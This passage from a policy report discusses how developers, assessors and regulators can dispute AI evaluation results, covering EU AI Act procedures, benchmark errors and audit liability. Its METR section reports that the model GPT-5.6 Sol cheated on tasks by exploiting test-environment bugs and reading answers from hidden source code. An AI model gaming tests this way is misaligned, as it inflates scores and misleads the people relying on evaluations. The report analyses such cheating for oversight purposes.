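A developer can first object to the outside expert the Commission has appointed. In assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with that or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. It may dismiss the expert if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This standard is hard to meet, but a lower one would let a developer delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

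Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes of evidence. It can get every document that the findings mention, with confidential information removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names can normally read the file without redactions, but they can't tell the developer what they read.

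If the Commission fines a developer, the developer can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. *Recital 169*, part of the AI Act's preamble in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy, confirms that the Court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act.

These rights protect developers from unfair penalties better than from mistaken evaluations. Under the regulation, a developer can reply once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, but has no general right to comment when the evaluators finish their work. The Act's Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also applies the EU's general rules on product supervision, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a decision against it, unless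 the matter is too urgent. This right doesn't apply to an evaluation that leads to no decision.

The exception for urgency matters because the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the law. The Commission kept this power from the draft regulation despite objections from CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of the technology trade group. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act doesn't authorise such measures against models, that the draft gave developers no right to be heard, and that an order could disrupt many products built on a model.

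The complaint about hearings is partly right. Article 94 should guarantee a hearing in ordinary cases, but interim measures are for urgent ones, so a developer may have to withdraw a model before it is heard. That is reasonable if the model could cause serious harm within days. The regulation should still have guaranteed a prompt hearing afterwards, because a few months off the market could cost a developer more than a fine. It is for the Court to decide whether the Commission had the authority to create the power.

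### Choosing between 11.3, 71 and 270 hours

A second assessor or anyone else who doubted METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol would first need to know what METR meant by cheating. METR defines it as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

METR made three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. The fairest for comparing it with other models is 11.3 hours, which counts cheating as failure. That estimate may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The highest estimate, which counts cheating as success, is more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. It is probably too high, because a model that finds the answer in hidden source code hasn't shown that it could write the software.

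Discarding the attempts, which looks like a sensible compromise, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

The choice of figure changes how much progress a reader would infer. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

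To choose among the estimates, a reader would need these parts of the record:

- The instructions for each task, to see whether they prohibited what the model did.
- The transcripts METR marked as cheating, to see whether the model cheated and how much of the task it had already solved honestly.
- The other successful transcripts, because any cheating that METR missed would make even 11.3 hours too high.
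- A list of all the runs with the length of each task and the original and final marks, so that the reader can fit the curve again.
- The dated scoring rule, to confirm that METR didn't choose it after seeing the results.
- The prompts and harness, which may have affected how often the model cheated.

METR's post gives the three estimates and a few examples of cheating, but no list of runs, so an outsider can't recalculate the estimates. On the published evidence, 11.3 hours is the best figure for comparing models, but it is a poor basis for a safety decision because it may understate what the model can do. METR was right not to endorse any of the three estimates.

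More records would narrow the dispute but not end it, because no transcript can show what the model would have done without the shortcut. A better test would be to fix the bugs, state the rules more clearly and rerun the same tasks. Only OpenAI can give an assessor access to the same saved version of the model, so little more can be settled unless OpenAI agrees.

### Re-running a test

A second run can give a different result from the first without either being wrong or dishonest. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. According to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. Epoch's own run gave 11% with a different harness, the software used to run the model on the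 test. Both figures could be accurate, because the model had different help in each run. A reader who wanted to know what customers could do with o3-mini would have to find out which set-up was closer to the product.

Two honest runs of the same test can also differ by chance. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the two scores will differ by about 14 percentage points or more roughly one time in twenty, so a gap of five points does not prove that either score is wrong. Assessors should therefore agree before a re-run how large a difference would count as a contradiction.

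Few published results can be compared with a report from another party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. That party could be the developer or an outsider, so the figure doesn't measure how often the developer is the only source. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

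The reports also rarely include enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports included 0.0%. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the database didn't capture. Even so, a second assessor who got a different score often couldn't tell whether the developer had made a mistake or used a different prompt.

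### Checking a random sample

A challenger with access to the transcripts doesn't have to read them all. Suppose 2% are faulty, perhaps because someone gave them the wrong mark. The chance that one random transcript is sound is 0.98, so the chance that n of them are all sound is 0.98<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one faulty transcript is therefore

1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>

With 149 transcripts this comes to just over 95%. The same calculation works for a record of 10,000 transcripts or a million, so a challenger can check a large evaluation by reading a small fraction of it. More reading is necessary when faults are rarer. If 1% of the transcripts were faulty, the challenger would have to read 299 for the same confidence, and if 0.1% were faulty, 2,995.

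The formula assumes that readers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only four in five faults, the number of checks needed rises from 149 to 186. The formula also assumes that the challenger draws the sample, and does so after the assessor has finalised the record. An assessor that knew in advance which transcripts a regulator would read could take extra care with those.

Random checks are less useful when a few runs determine the result, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If five of 1,000 runs were decisive, a random sample of 149 would miss all five about 45% of the time. A challenger should therefore read every successful run on the longest tasks and sample the rest.

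Sampling can't find faulty runs that are missing from the record. If the assessor left out every run in which the model did something dangerous, a challenger could read all the remaining transcripts and find nothing wrong. The challenger has to sample from a list that the assessor didn't control, such as an independent ledger of runs. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no ledger, but the agents' messages served the same purpose.

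### Errors in the tests

Even a perfect record of an evaluation gives a wrong score if the test is faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

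FrontierMath scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch collected on the news site backlist. The old scores were therefore probably good enough for choosing the best model, but because they were too low, they could have misled someone deciding whether a model was below a danger threshold. Epoch recalculated scores for only a selection of notable models, and readers can't safely compare the other models' old scores with the new ones.

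SWE-bench Verified had a different mixture of faults. It contains 500 real software problems, and a model passes if its repair satisfies automatic checks. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 but explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it had lost confidence in it. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had checks that rejected working repairs.

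That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If no legitimate repair could pass any of them, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been partly due to this ceiling.

OpenAI also reported growing contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. Contamination raises scores and the faulty checks lower them, by amounts that will differ between models, so nobody can correct the old scores by adding the same number of points to each.

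OpenAI had looked only at problems that models often failed. Such an audit can find checks that are too strict, but it will tend to miss checks that accept bad repairs, because models pass those problems easily. OpenAI also sells models that compete on the benchmark, so a second opinion was useful. Epoch AI provided one in *SWE-bench Verified*, which reviews the benchmark and labels it "Flawed".

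OpenAI recommended moving to another test, SWE-bench Pro, which helps with future models but leaves the published scores uncorrected. Epoch's approach to FrontierMath was better for people who had relied on the old results, because Epoch gave the corrected test a new version number and reran some earlier models. Rerunning models works only while they are still available.

### What regulators can do with a disputed finding

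The European Commission can get access to a model's weights, the computers that run the model and anything the developer lets its own employees use. If a developer and an assessor disagreed about a result, the Commission could appoint someone to repeat the test on the same model. It can also reopen a closed case if it discovers that it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

American state officials would find it harder to dispute a finding. In Illinois, the developer's redactions may hide the evidence in dispute, and California's plan to give regulators unredacted findings isn't law. California can remove an auditor from its registry for breaking the rules, which may deter others but doesn't correct the auditor's report.

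Members of the public mostly depend on regulators to act for them. In the EU, a company that builds products on someone else's model has a slightly stronger position, because if it complains, the Commission must let it comment before dropping the case. An ordinary user who believes an assessor missed a danger does not have this right.

### How much an audit counts in court

An outsider may first see the excluded runs in a lawsuit, since courts can usually order each side to hand over relevant documents. In California, a developer will also be able to cite its audit if someone claims that an AI model caused harm. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

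Earlier drafts, collected by CalMatters, would have protected developers much more. In one version, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated the claim by proving that an approved body had certified its model. The next version instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could have overturned this presumption with evidence. Under the final act, the court weighs the audit along with everything else.

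Suppose an auditor confirms in March that a filter blocks questions about making poisons. An engineer switches the filter off in May, and in June a user poisons somebody with the model's help. Under the first draft, the developer would have escaped liability if the certificate was still in force. Under the final act, the victim's lawyers can win by proving that the filter was switched off in May, without disputing the March audit. The final rule is better because an audit describes a product on particular dates, and developers change their products often.

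The wording mentions that an audit took place but not what it found. The lawyers writing on Mondaq find the phrase unclear and suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But a critical audit could instead help the victim, especially if the developer ignored its recommendations. Developers may therefore hesitate to commission voluntary audits that could become evidence against them, or may commission narrow ones that are unlikely to find much. A legal duty to undergo a full audit would remove that choice.

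### Who should settle technical disputes

Courts are slow, and few judges have experience with scoring rules for AI tests. A regulator can act faster, but it may be reluctant to admit that an evaluation it commissioned was wrong. Under the EU procedure, the Commission appoints the evaluators, hears the developer's objections and decides on the fine. No independent body considers the evidence until the case reaches the Court of Justice.

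A small panel of technical experts could decide narrower questions earlier, such as whether a transcript shows cheating or whether a second run used the same settings. The AI Act's scientific panel has the expertise, but the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. Any member who had worked on a case would have to stand aside when the panel reviewed it.

Agreeing beforehand on the consequences of a fault can also reduce disputes. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose voiding a benchmark for a model once a measure of contamination reaches 0.40, and reporting "N/A" instead of a score. Under such a rule, a developer could dispute the measurement but couldn't argue that its own case deserved an exception. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice. Such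 rules also can't replace judgement, since METR had a standard rule for cheating and still concluded that the rule gave an unreliable answer.

After a dispute is settled, the correction has to reach everyone who relied on the earlier result. The database that Reuel and colleagues built could help, because it links each score to the exact test and subset behind it. For example, it traces a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to one group of advanced questions in a particular version of the test. If those questions turned out to be faulty, anyone could look up the affected scores. The database also has an optional field for marking a benchmark as out of date. A panel could make its rulings more useful by requiring the assessor to log each one beside the original score, with the date and the reason.

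### Secrecy and delay

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for closing a dispute to outsiders than developers sometimes suggest, because the challenger doesn't have to be a competitor. The EU's system of named outside experts lets a specialist check confidential evidence without revealing it to a competitor. The Commission can also require anyone claiming secrecy to justify the claim for each document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if they don't. American states could easily copy that rule.

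Transcripts that explain how to make a weapon need tighter control. A few people with security clearance can review them and publish their decision and the number of disputed transcripts, but not the contents. The public would have to trust the reviewers, but that is better than trusting only the developer and the assessor it hired.

Test questions are harder to protect, because the people who most want to see them may also be able to train a model on them. The Commission can make a developer turn off logging during an evaluation so that the developer can't collect the questions. But then the developer has no record of its own to use in disputing the result. Its outside experts might find the transcripts in the Commission's file, but the regulation bars access to the Commission's internal documents and doesn't specify whether these include test transcripts. The Commission should give those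 experts the transcripts, since a developer can't answer a finding if nobody on its side knows what the evaluators asked.

The coding test SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, so anyone could inspect them, but models could also learn them in training. To reduce that risk, a test's publisher could keep the questions private while the test is in use, let a few outside experts check them for errors, and publish everything when it retires the test.

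Developers might also object to an unfavorable finding just to delay its publication. The temptation is greatest when the model is already on sale, because the developer can keep selling it without a published warning until the dispute ends. If the developer can't release the model until then, it has a strong reason to resolve the dispute quickly, but the assessor may be under pressure to give way.

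The EU rules limit delay. The Commission doesn't have to consider replies that arrive after its deadline, and it must weigh the effect on the investigation before extending a deadline. The time limit for imposing a fine stops running while a case is before the Court, so a developer can't escape a fine by prolonging an appeal. Assessors could put a similar deadline for replies in their contracts. If the developer had 21 days to comment, the assessor could publish on day 22 with the developer's reply attached, or with a note that none had arrived.
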